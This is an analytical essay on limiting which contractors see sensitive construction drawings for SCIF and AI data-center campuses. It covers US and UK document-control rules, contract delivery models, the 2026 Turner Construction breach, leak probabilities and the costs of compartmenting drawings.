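Version 1.5.1 of the technical specification, dated July 2021, appears to still be in force, although some recent accounts suggest otherwise. In *Leasing SCIF Space*, Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) describe a 2025 update as the largest change to SCIF standards in 15 years, with new requirements for radio shielding and for plans to bring older facilities up to standard. But Brown and colleagues still cited version 1.5.1 in March 2026. They also described a January 15, 2025 memo that ended reaccreditation under older standards and set deadlines of December 2025 for reviewing SCIFs and December 2028 for upgrading them.

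The two accounts give similar deadlines, so the "update" was probably this memo and not a new edition of the specification. *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission*, from the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield, reports that a later memo, dated May 4, 2026, withdrew the earlier memo's requirement for upgrade plans. It also says that version 1.5.1 remains the baseline and that a revision is coming.

The 2023 edition of UFC 4-010-05 is also listed as active in WBDG's online library of building standards, under *UFC 4-010-05 SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction*. Under its own terms, any newer version of the technical specification will take precedence over it, so a contract signed now should name the version it relies on and state who pays if a new one changes the work. The changes that Stolley and colleagues describe mostly concern shielding, equipment and access controls, so they would alter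 the contents of the drawings more than the rules on who receives them.

### "Build to the drawings, not to the standard"

Brown and colleagues recommend that designers tell contractors to "build to the drawings" rather than "build to ICD 705", the intelligence directive behind the SCIF rules. They give no reason on the slide, but the advice makes sense for both security and quality.

Suppose a floor plan labels a room "Controlled Space", but a note beside it requires the walls to be built to ICD 705. Every bidder can tell from the note that the room is a SCIF, so the neutral label no longer hides its purpose. The contractor also has to interpret a long technical document. If the designer instead draws three layers of wallboard, sealant along the top and bottom, and paint up to the structural ceiling, the crew can build the wall without reading the directive. The designer, who has discussed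 the requirements with the site security manager, remains responsible for interpreting them.

This method provides limited secrecy because the technical specification and UFC 4-010-05 are both public. A contractor who has built several SCIFs will recognize the wall immediately. The method mostly hides the room's purpose from people who have never worked on a SCIF and from people with little expertise who skim a stolen drawing set.

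A crew that doesn't know the purpose of a detail may also change it. For example, a data-center drawing might show two conduits on opposite sides of a corridor without explaining that the network needs separate routes. An installer who finds a pipe in the way could reasonably move one conduit next to the other, since both would still reach the right room. The drawing therefore needs a fixed minimum distance between the conduits and an instruction to ask before moving either one. If the instruction appears only beside the most sensitive items, it will reveal which items those are, so the designer should use it for ordinary items too.

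The other safeguard is inspection, and UFC 4-010-05 calls for the site security manager to inspect the work periodically, including parts that later work will cover. Explaining a feature's purpose, which RIBA counts as a benefit, is probably better for a vehicle barrier that everybody can see, but exact drawings and frequent inspections are safer for alarm wiring.

### Sensitive but unclassified US buildings

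Most federal buildings are not SCIFs, but their drawings can still be sensitive. Agencies protect many of these drawings as CUI under 32 CFR Part 2002, a regulation that applies across the executive branch. In notices issued in September 2026, ISOO (2026), which oversees the CUI program, confirmed that agencies must still mark this information consistently, protect it in computer systems and physical spaces, and give contractors clear guidance on handling it.

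A CUI document carries a banner marking, normally "CUI" or "CONTROLLED", and names the agency that designated it. Some categories need further markings. The document may be shared if doing so serves a lawful government purpose, unless the agency has added tighter limits. This test is looser than need-to-know, because a contractor's whole estimating department might serve a lawful government purpose when only one estimator needs the electrical plan.

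The General Services Administration (GSA) makes the test stricter in its contracts. Its standard clause on building information limits access to people with a need to know and applies to bidders, contractors, lessors, suppliers and manufacturers. Before a contractor sends out a document it has created, GSA must review it for controlled content. This includes drawings that specialist firms produce.

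Checks on recipients begin at the bidding stage. An agency can attach controlled drawings to a notice on SAM.gov, the federal contracting site, so firms must log in and request access before opening them. The agency then knows which firm is asking, but not what its staff will do with the files. The clause requires approved encryption for electronic transfers outside GSA's network. Anyone who mails paper drawings or storage devices must use a service that confirms delivery.

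The record-keeping rule is simple enough for a private owner to copy. The contractor records the name of each firm or public body that receives controlled building information, the person there responsible for protecting it, that person's contact details and a description of what was sent. If a general contractor sends a plant-room plan to a mechanical firm, which sends part of it to a duct factory, the general contractor's list includes the mechanical firm and the mechanical firm's list includes the factory. On a federal building, the general contractor collects both lists at the end of the work and gives them to GSA, which can withhold final payment until it receives them.

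The lists show which firms had copies, but not every employee who opened one. If a drawing leaks, investigators can use the lists to narrow the search to perhaps a dozen companies. They would need a watermark or access log to narrow it further.

When the work ends, the firms return or destroy the drawings, and the contractor then notifies GSA that it and its subcontractors have done so. The CUI regulation requires destruction to leave the information unreadable, indecipherable and irrecoverable. The contractor may keep a record copy, so at least one sensitive copy often remains outside the government.

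Drawings covered by the rules can still be unmarked. ISOO lists three types of permitted marking waiver: limited waivers within an agency, similar waivers for older material, and waivers for urgent circumstances. An agency may therefore hold a large archive of unmarked plans, and a contractor who receives one by mistake should not assume that it is public. Written rules also do not ensure good practice, as the exposed blueprints at GSA showed.

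Small firms bear much of the burden. Brown and colleagues list several difficulties of SCIF design, including secure servers, limits on staff, and the cost of passing CUI requirements down to small businesses. A ceiling installer with eight employees may decide that one federal job is not worth a new computer system. Giving that installer an interface drawing with no controlled content would avoid most of the cost.

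### UK OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE contracts

The UK has three levels of classification: OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE is a marking for OFFICIAL information that could do more harm than other information at that level if it leaked. It fills roughly the same role as CUI, but CUI is not part of the US classification system.

The Ministry of Defence applies the marking to its suppliers through contract conditions. A security aspects letter identifies which parts of the work are OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. For a data building, it might list the alarm layout and the network routes but not the steel frame. The contractor can then mark its own new drawings without asking the ministry about each one. This is quicker than GSA's review, but it relies on the contractor to recognize sensitive details that the letter describes only in general terms.

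The conditions limit access to people who need to know and require the ministry's written consent for disclosure to anyone outside the contractor's and subcontractors' staff. Firms must lock documents away when not using them and encrypt them when sending them over the internet. Plans and drawings that the ministry issues remain its property, so the contractor must return them or, if told to, destroy them. Destroyed documents must be very difficult or impossible to reconstruct. Subcontractors who handle the material must accept equivalent conditions.

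These terms are stronger than those in most commercial non-disclosure agreements, but they are still contractual. Marking a drawing does not give a private owner the ministry's rights. A British data-center company that stamped its own camera plan "OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE" would only confuse recipients. It should use its own labels and write the handling rules into its contracts.

### What AI-security proposals add

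Building rules start with the document to be protected, while proposals for securing advanced AI start with the attacker to be stopped. A 2024 report on model weights by the research organization RAND defines five security levels by the attackers a developer can withstand, from amateurs at Level 1 to top-priority operations by the most capable states at Level 5. These levels help an owner decide how much to spend, but they do not by themselves settle whether a cabling firm may see the fiber routes.

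The draft Security Level 5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues is more relevant because it covers construction. An owner might divide its drawings along the draft's Red Zone boundaries, require the equivalent of a construction security plan before any firm receives a Red Zone drawing, and use ordinary contract terms for the rest.

The US government's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. It assigns the work to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, and leaves them to decide what the standards will require. Rules on construction drawings would fall outside NIST's July 2026 draft, which leaves the building itself to a related initiative.

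The SCIF rules already used by the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies offer a model, but copying them would leave gaps. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center wrote the SCIF specification to protect intelligence from stray signals, observation, disclosure and undetected entry. A saboteur may only want to stop the servers, without entering the room that holds the model weights. If the accredited area contains only the data hall, the generator yard and cooling plant could fall outside the plan that controls the hall's drawings. A standard for AI data centers should cover drawings of the generators and cooling plant even where those systems need no intelligence accreditation.

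Scale is another difficulty. Cushman & Wakefield says planning, building and accrediting a SCIF takes 12 to 24 months or longer in most cases. An accrediting official can review every drawing for a suite of offices, but a large AI campus may have thousands of sheets, with revisions every few weeks. The official would probably have to approve standard designs and distribution rules, then check only the exceptions and a sample of the other drawings.

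### What binds a private data center

Most of these rules apply to a private data center only when it has a government customer. The CUI regulation binds federal agencies directly, and they pass its requirements to companies through contracts and agreements. Drawings a company makes for its own purposes are not CUI just because they would help an attacker. The table shows how the requirements vary by customer.

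| Situation | Rules on drawings | Why they apply |
|---|---|---|
| All customers are commercial | None of the SCIF, CUI or OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE rules | The owner may adopt similar rules voluntarily |
| GSA rents part of the building | GSA's rules for controlled information about that space | Lease |
| A US agency gives the owner marked drawings of a federal site | CUI handling rules for those drawings | Contract or agreement |
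| An agency sponsors a SCIF in one part of the building | Construction security plan for the SCIF's documents | Government sponsorship and contract |
| The UK Ministry of Defence places sensitive work there | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE conditions for the listed parts of the work | Contract |

Some duties come directly from law. Anyone who discloses classified drawings without authorization may commit a crime, whatever the contract says. A campus that owns large generators or high-voltage equipment connected to the grid may also have to protect certain information under mandatory US standards for electrical reliability. Those standards concern grid control systems, so they would not cover the camera plan or the data-hall layout.

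A US owner can also get some legal protection for drawings it voluntarily gives the government. Under the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program, a company may submit security information about its facilities to the Department of Homeland Security. If the department accepts the material, the government must protect it and withhold it from public-records requests. The protection does not cover copies the company gives its architect or trade contractors, and it does not remove a floor plan already on a county's website.

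An owner with both commercial and government customers has to decide whether to run separate drawing controls for each. Applying the government rules to the entire campus would be simple to explain, but it would burden painters and landscapers who never work near the government's rooms. Separate rules are cheaper if the shared drawings are neutral. Shared equipment makes this difficult, because the same switchgear may supply both the SCIF and the commercial halls. Before design begins, the owner and the site security manager should agree on which version of the switchgear drawings each group will use.

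## Whether the full layout can be kept from any single contractor

On the invented campus, no firm in the access matrix receives more than three of the six compartments in full. The company managed this partly by hiring the low-voltage trade and the security specialists itself. Many owners prefer to pay one contractor to be responsible for the entire building, and that contractor will expect to see the entire design. Whether an owner can keep the full layout from every contractor therefore depends heavily on the type of contract, which owners tend to choose for cost and speed.

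### Who has to see everything

Most large data centers so far have used design-build contracts, according to King & Spalding. Gravel2Gavel points out that the designers under these contracts work for the contractor instead of the owner. An owner who asked the engineer to hide a drawing from the contractor would therefore be asking the engineer to keep a secret from its own client.

The owner can still leave the computing equipment out of the contract. King & Spalding distinguish a "shell", a building with ventilation and cooling where the owner installs its own computers, from a turnkey facility, where the contractor also supplies the specialist computing equipment. A contractor building a shell needs to know each rack's load and connection points, but not which machines it will hold or which customers will use them.

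Under construction management, the owner signs separate contracts with the designers, suppliers and trades, and a management firm coordinates them without taking responsibility for the construction. None of the trades needs the full design for its own work. The management firm probably does, if its job includes checking that the work packages fit together, so splitting the contracts can still leave one outside firm that sees the full design.

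An owner with enough engineers can do this coordination itself. Only its own staff then need the full layout, but the owner takes on much more risk. Bracewell (2026), another law firm, warns that owners who hold the contracts directly are more responsible for cost overruns from design gaps or coordination failures, need a strong internal team, and have no single firm to hold accountable.

| Delivery model | Who must see the full layout | What the owner takes on |
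|---|---|---|
| Turnkey design-build | The design-builder | Little coordination |
| Design-build shell | Nobody outside the owner's team, though the design-builder sees all but the data-hall equipment | Installing the computers |
| Construction management | The outside manager, if it checks how the packages fit | Contracts with every firm and the cost of gaps between them |
| Owner-held contracts with in-house coordination | Only the owner's staff | All of the coordination as well |

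Some owners already divide large projects for commercial reasons. King & Spalding say that AI data centers costing $5 billion to $10 billion or more may use different pricing for different packages. For example, the most critical parts, where the owner has more experience and wants more transparency, can go into one package and the civil works into another. An owner could put compartment boundaries in the same places with little extra contract work.

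An AI developer that rents its building has less control over who sees the drawings. Under a build-to-suit lease, which King & Spalding sees becoming more common, a landlord builds a facility to the tenant's specifications and leases it to them, usually for 15 to 20 years. The tenant may have the most to lose from a leak, but the landlord chooses the contractors. The tenant should agree with the landlord on rules for sharing the drawings before design begins.

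### Coverage on the invented campus

A simple way to compare these arrangements is by each party's coverage, the share of the six compartments it holds in full. Interface drawings do not count toward coverage. The general contractor in the access matrix holds three compartments (site and structure, power, and cooling), so its coverage is 50 percent.

The table compares the matrix with a turnkey design-build contract for the same campus. Under the turnkey contract, the design-builder takes over all the design work and the general contractor's role, while the company hires a separate commissioning agent.

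| Party | Owner-held contracts for sensitive work | Turnkey design-build |
|---|---|---|
| General contractor or design-builder | 50% | 100% |
| Mechanical and electrical engineer | 33% | Part of the design-builder's team |
| Network designer | 33% | Part of the design-builder's team |
| Security designer | 33% | Part of the design-builder's team |
| Architect | 17% | Part of the design-builder's team |
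| Commissioning agent | 33% | 33% |
| Electrical, mechanical and low-voltage trades | 17% each | 17% each |
| Smallest group that holds all six compartments | Three parties | One party |

At least three contractors would have to combine their drawings to assemble the full layout. The group must include the network designer, who alone has the complete data-hall equipment drawings, and the security designer, who alone has the security device drawings. Together they also have the drawings of the network routes, site and structure, but not those of power and cooling, which the engineer, the general contractor or the commissioning agent could supply.

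With a design-build shell, the design-builder would hold five compartments, or 83 percent, and would need only the data-hall designer to complete the set. On the original campus, the company could instead use separate designers for the network routes and the data-hall cabling. It would then take at least four firms to complete the set, but one more firm would hold sensitive drawings.

An owner should count contractors by parent company as well as by firm. Turner Construction, the largest general contractor in the United States, also has engineering, technical services and supply-chain businesses, according to *Turner Achieves Record Revenue and Backlog in 2025* (2026), a release from its parent, Grupo ACS. If one parent owned both the network designer and the security designer, two companies could assemble the layout that the matrix divides among three.

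Coverage is calculated as if all compartments were equally important, but some matter more than others. The electrical trade's coverage is only 17 percent, but its one compartment shows which equipment has no spare, and a saboteur might not need anything else. A firm with low coverage lacks the full layout, but its drawings can still be dangerous.

### Three roles that need a wide view

The general contractor's share of the layout will tend to rise above 50 percent. If its document manager also administers the drawing platform, it can open every compartment, regardless of the access the matrix assigns. Its contract may also increase its share. Bracewell reports that owners increasingly want guarantees of uptime, redundancy and successful integrated testing. Few contractors will willingly guarantee a system they are not allowed to inspect, so the company has to show the contractor more of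 the design or accept a narrower guarantee. This is probably the most serious objection to dividing the layout, because an owner who wants one firm to be responsible for the whole facility will find it hard to justify showing that firm only half of it.

The model coordinator is not in the matrix because the company employs its own. An outside coordinator with the complete federated model would have 100 percent coverage, and the smallest complete group would fall from three parties to one. Restricted clash detection keeps the trades from seeing each other's models, but whoever runs the check can still see all of them.

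The company could give an outside coordinator only the shapes, without the circuits, equipment makers or customers. The coordinator could still see where every pipe, camera and cable tray goes, which is most of what people mean by a layout, even though by the strict definition it would hold none of the compartments in full. A company that wants to keep the full layout from every contractor should have one of its own employees do the coordinating.

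The commissioning agent may need more than its current 33 percent coverage. According to Gravel2Gavel, power, cooling, controls and connectivity have to work together under simulated operating conditions, and problems often arise where these systems meet. To test whether a second fiber route takes over if the first fails, the agent needs to know which equipment serves each route. Full network drawings would raise its coverage to 50 percent.

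The company's network staff could run that part of the test themselves and tell the agent only whether it passed. But if both routes depend on the same electrical panel, the agent and the staff might each miss the connection, because the agent knows the power system and the staff know the network. Integrated tests are meant to find this kind of fault. It would be safer to let the agent read the network drawings in a viewing room during the test week.

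### What people on site can see

Anyone who works in a building learns part of its layout without looking at a drawing. An electrician who spends four months in a corridor sees the cable trays before the ceiling covers them and notices which doors get the heaviest locks. The general contractor's superintendent, who runs the daily work, walks through nearly every room. Under the matrix, the general contractor receives only interface drawings for the security devices, but the superintendent will see many of the cameras as soon as the specialists mount them.

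A worker's memory is less useful to an attacker than a file. It covers only the places where that person worked, and nobody can search or copy it. A worker also cannot tell just by looking which circuit a conduit carries or which alarms a card reader triggers. A large set of phone photographs narrows the gap considerably, especially if the worker took them before the walls were closed.

The company can limit each worker's badge to the areas where their crew is working that week. In the most sensitive rooms, it can ban personal phones and provide a site camera for necessary pictures. Builders constantly photograph their work to record progress and settle disputes. Those photographs need the same grades as the drawings, because a picture of an open ceiling above the meet-me room may reveal as much as the cable plan.

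Someone with a legitimate reason to be on site could also exploit poorly secured systems without any drawings. Gravel2Gavel warns that temporary systems, open network ports and factory-set passwords can make a data center vulnerable before handover, and recommends that contracts require secure settings and control of login details throughout construction.

SCIF projects deal with workers directly, through rules on who may build and inspections by the site security manager. A commercial owner with a thousand people on site can do this for a few rooms at most. Restricting drawings does little against a recruited worker, but it limits what a thief in another country can copy, which in one night can be far more than a worker could photograph in a year.

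### One design on many campuses

Each campus has its own matrix, but the same firms may work on several campuses. King & Spalding advises owners who plan several data centers to sign framework agreements with contractors and engineers, which set the terms for a series of projects. Combining these agreements with a standard design saves time and money, but it also means that a firm can see parts of the design on one campus that it was not shown on another.

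Suppose the company builds three campuses to the same design. One contractor installs the power systems at the first, the cooling at the second and the network cabling at the third. Its coverage in each project's matrix is 17 percent, but across the three projects it has received half of the design. If the company later hires the same contractor as a design-builder for a fourth campus, its coverage reaches 100 percent, and the restrictions on the other three become much less effective.

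The company should therefore keep a register for each design, listing every firm that has worked from it on any campus. It can also keep the power and cooling systems standard, since they bring most of the savings, and vary what the site allows, such as camera positions, room codes and fiber routes. However, operating staff who move between campuses will find the differences annoying and may make mistakes.

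Contractors also work for many owners at once. Pattanaik (2025) reported that Turner's advanced-technology work, which covers data centers, chip factories and biopharmaceutical sites, included more than 250 projects for over 30 clients. Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Overtake Offices in US Construction-Spending Shift* (2026) reports that Turner led construction of Meta's campus near Columbus, Ohio, which Meta began in 2017 and has since expanded. A builder that stays with one customer for that long probably knows the customer's designs very well.

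The whole market is fairly concentrated. *Contractors Hit Craft Ceiling* (Adolphus and Keller, 2026) reports the trade magazine ENR's ranking of the 400 largest US contractors. These firms earned $101.1 billion in 2025 from telecommunications, the category that includes data centers and has grown mainly because of them. Turner came second with $9.3 billion, or about 9 percent of that total. The top four firms earned about 36 percent and the top 20 earned 83 percent. Owners who want an experienced builder have few to choose from, so a thief who breaks into one of these builders may find designs that belong to several competing owners.

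### The Turner Construction breach

In July 2026, intruders got into Turner Construction's systems. The most reliable account of what they reached is the notice that Turner Construction (2026) filed with California's attorney general. The dates of the attackers' claims come from Bousquin (2026), in *Turner discloses data breach of salary info, bank accounts, SSNs*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
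| July 2 to 15 | Intruders have access to certain Turner systems |
| July 24 | A criminal group called Payouts King announces a victim without naming it |
| July 27 | Turner confirms that the intruders accessed files containing personal information |
| August 11 | The group names Turner |
| August 18 | Turner sends letters to the people affected |

The files contained names, home addresses, dates of birth, salaries, bank details for direct deposit, and US Social Security or Canadian Social Insurance numbers. They may also have included passport numbers for a limited number of people. Turner Construction wrote to 6,098 Californians, informed federal law enforcement, hired outside investigators and offered five years of credit monitoring. Bisnow's *Turner Construction Hit With Cyberattack, Hackers Claim Leaks Of Military Info, NDAs* (2026) added disclosures from Texas, Massachusetts and Vermont,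 bringing the total to 13,462 people.

Payouts King claimed a much larger theft of 27.2 terabytes. The files it listed included engineering documents, military project files, litigation records, contracts and non-disclosure agreements. Some reportedly fell under US export controls on defense items. A Turner spokesperson told Bisnow that the company "does not comment on claims made by criminal organizations."

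The claimed size is possible. Copying 27.2 terabytes in 14 days would require a steady 180 megabits per second, which a large company's internet connection can carry, although monitoring software should detect it. The total is more than 40 times the SharePoint data that criminals claimed to have taken from CyrusOne. It could include a great many building models, but the files' contents cannot be determined from their size. The claim about military files is plausible because, as Bisnow notes, Turner has $2.8 billion in government awards, including work at a US Air Force engineering complex.

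By early December 2026, no known report had shown that the thieves took data-center owners' drawings. Turner's notice does not settle whether they did, because its purpose was to warn people about their personal information. A company can meet that duty without telling the public whether it lost a customer's electrical plans. Turner also said in the notice that the investigation was continuing and that it would add significant new facts.

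Data centers made up about 37 percent of Turner's $44.3 billion backlog at the end of 2025, according to Grupo ACS, or roughly $16 billion of work still to do. The backlog had grown to $48.9 billion by the end of March 2026, and data centers drove much of that quarter's growth, according to Turner Construction's *Turner Accelerates Growth as New Orders Increase by Nearly 50%* (2026). These figures suggest that many owners had reason to worry in August, but they don't show what the intruders copied.

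Turner sent its letters 47 days after the intruders first got in. An owner needs to know about an intrusion much sooner, even if the contractor does not yet know which files were taken, because the owner may want to change locks, camera positions or network settings. Contracts should require the contractor to report within a few days any intrusion into a system that holds the owner's drawings, and to keep a list of those drawings so that the owner knows what to check.

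Designers are targets too. Edelson Lechtzin's *AECOM Data Breach Investigation* (2026), a September press release from a law firm looking into a class action, says that hackers allege they took more than one terabyte from AECOM, the engineering company whose designers described SCIF planning. The law firm has an interest in publicizing this allegation. But if large designers and large builders both attract thieves, an owner has to consider the chance of a leak from any of the firms that hold its drawings.

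### How the number of holders changes the odds

Suppose each firm with sensitive drawings has a 2 percent chance of leaking them during a project, independently of the others. The probability that none of *n* firms leaks is then 0.98ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is about 55 percent with 40 firms and about 10 percent with five. The 2 percent figure is illustrative, and real firms differ a great deal.

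The benefit of cutting the list from 40 holders to five depends on what each firm holds, although on these numbers the cut looks far more useful than any software. If the five firms each have the whole design, the chance that the full layout leaks is 10 percent. If each of the 40 firms has only one compartment, with six or seven firms for each, the full layout gets out only if every compartment has at least one firm that leaks. Assuming leaks are independent, the probability of that is about four in a million.

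So dividing the drawings among more firms makes at least one leak more likely and a complete leak much less likely. Which matters more depends on the attacker. A saboteur may need only the power compartment, which has seven holders in this example and about a 13 percent chance of leaking. A spy who wants to reach particular servers unnoticed would probably need several compartments.

Breaches at different firms are not independent, because one event can hit many of them. The firms may store the drawings on the same platform, connect the same scheduling app or belong to the same parent company. Criminals also target many firms in the same industry. *Payouts King*, a page by the security company WatchGuard about the criminal group of that name, lists American construction and architecture firms among the group's victims. SiliconANGLE's *Blackstone, KKR and CME targeted in vishing wave tied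 to BlackFile crew* (2026) describes another group that spent June and July targeting investment firms and law firms with fraudulent websites registered in their names. None of the firms had confirmed a breach, but a construction industry with a few dominant builders could attract a similar campaign.

Employees can have the same effect when they use unapproved AI tools. *Contractors worry about ‘shadow AI’ use by employees* (Thibault, 2026) reports a warning from the law firm Jones Walker that entering proprietary information into these tools puts bidding and scheduling data at risk. If estimators at ten firms all paste drawings into the same tool, one fault in it could expose drawings from all ten firms.

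If a quarter of each firm's 2 percent risk came from a shared event that would expose every firm, the chance of at least one leak among 40 holders would fall from 55 to about 46 percent, because some of the leaks would happen at the same time. But the chance that all six compartments leak would rise from 4 in a million to at least 5,000 in a million. The benefit of dividing the drawings therefore depends mostly on how separate the holders are. Six compartments on one platform with one administrator give little protection against a theft from that platform.

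### What withholding costs

Withholding information makes mistakes harder to see. The mechanical trade on the invented campus receives no drawings of the network routes or security devices, only reserved spaces that its pipes must avoid. If one of those spaces is out of date, the trade can install a coolant pipe where a cable tray has to go, and nothing in its drawings will look wrong. The mistake may go unnoticed until the specialists arrive for late fit-out, when the pipe is full of coolant and the ceiling is nearly finished. The items an owner hides most carefully are often installed last, so conflicts with them tend to be the most expensive to fix.

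Questions from the site also take longer to answer. If a crew finds an obstruction that nobody in its firm is allowed to identify, someone with access to the other compartment has to answer. Suppose crews on a campus ask 3,000 questions, and 300 involve withheld drawings and each wait two extra days. Most of these delays do no harm because the crew can work elsewhere. But if 15 hold up tasks that determine the completion date, the campus could open 30 days late.

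There is little measured evidence on these costs. Bracewell and Gravel2Gavel describe coordination failures as a major risk on data-center projects but do not quantify them. Even a reliable average for construction rework would not show the cost of secrecy, since it would include bad workmanship, late changes of mind and many other unrelated causes. An owner can collect better evidence by recording every clash, site question and repair that happened because someone lacked a drawing, and adding up the cost each month.

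Until then, an owner can at least work out how much protection would justify a given cost. Epoch AI estimates that a 100-megawatt campus would cost about $3.8 billion, including $1.2 billion for the building, land and utilities. Suppose strict compartments add 1 percent to that $1.2 billion in rework, or $12 million, and delay the project by 30 days. If financing costs 10 percent a year, the delay adds about $31 million, for a total of $43 million. If an attack that relied on leaked drawings would cost the owner $1 billion, the restrictions would have to lower the chance of such an attack by 4.3 percentage points to pay for themselves.

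All the inputs except Epoch AI's are invented, and the $31 million assumes the owner has already bought the servers. Still, a reduction of 4.3 percentage points would be a lot to expect from controls on drawings when the attacker can also use satellite images, public permits and people on site. Restrictions that cost a tenth as much would need to lower the chance by only 0.43 points, which seems much more achievable.

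Contractors will want payment for the risk. Gravel2Gavel advises the parties to agree in advance on the extra time and compensation the contractor should get if owner-supplied equipment causes delays, including delays from incomplete vendor information. A contractor could reasonably ask for the same terms when the owner withholds a drawing. Without such a clause, the parties may argue for months over whether the contractor's mistake or the owner's secrecy caused a misplaced pipe.

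Need-to-know restrictions should never withhold information that people need for fire and electrical safety. Data-center equipment often has more than one source of power, including the grid, generators and batteries. An electrician whose drawings stop at the edge of a work package might switch off one supply and not know about another. Anyone who works on the equipment therefore needs to know every source that could make it live, and where to disconnect each one. The mechanical contractor needs this information too before opening a pump, although it otherwise receives only interface drawings for power.

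Fire protection also requires information from several compartments. When an alarm sounds, locked doors may have to open, fans to stop and dampers to close. Whoever designs this sequence needs to see the doors, ventilation and alarm wiring together. The crews who seal holes in fire-resistant walls need to know what passes through them, and firefighters need to know where the batteries are and how to cut the power.

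These needs do not require giving everybody the whole layout. A pump's safety sheet can list its supplies and disconnection points without showing the rest of the electrical system. But the people who prepare such sheets have to see everything relevant, and somebody independent should check their work, because an error could kill someone. If the company cannot prepare and check the sheets in time, it should release the full drawings to the workers concerned.

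### Ways to lower the cost

An owner can most directly keep the full layout from every contractor by employing the coordinator itself. On the campus, its coordinator can answer site questions, check interface drawings and run clash detection without asking anyone's permission. The owner needs at least two coordinators, because if one person has to approve every answer, the project stops when that person is ill. It also has to record what they open, since its own staff can leak too. An owner that builds one data center every ten years may struggle to hire such people, but one that builds continuously can move the same team from campus to campus.

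A cleared coordination room gives contractors a brief look at the combined model without giving them copies. The company vets one or two people from each major trade. They meet there every week, work through the conflicts and leave with instructions for their own systems. An experienced pipe fitter may notice in a minute that a valve will be impossible to reach, a problem clash detection would miss because nothing overlaps. The people in the room will learn a good deal about the layout, and a trade that sends its best coordinator loses that person for half a day. The room is better suited to working through crowded corridors and plant areas than to answering routine questions.

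The least disruptive option is to restrict only the security devices and the data-hall equipment, and share the other four compartments freely. Both can be added late in the project, and owners who buy a shell already handle the computing equipment themselves. The general trades can then build the structure, power, cooling and network routes from ordinary drawings, which should avoid most of the missed clashes and slow answers. But the general contractor's coverage would rise from 50 to 67 percent.

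If the company gives the four open compartments to every firm, the network designer and the security designer will each hold five of the six, and together they will hold all six. The company should therefore limit both specialists to the compartments the original matrix assigns them. It would then still take at least three firms to assemble all six, as under the full scheme.

An owner who worries more about sabotage than theft might also restrict the site-wide one-line diagram and issue it by building or by area. Removing one document from the open set is much less of a burden than closing the whole power compartment. For most private owners, the two-compartment version with an in-house coordinator is probably the best starting point. They can add a third compartment if there are few delays in the first few months on site.
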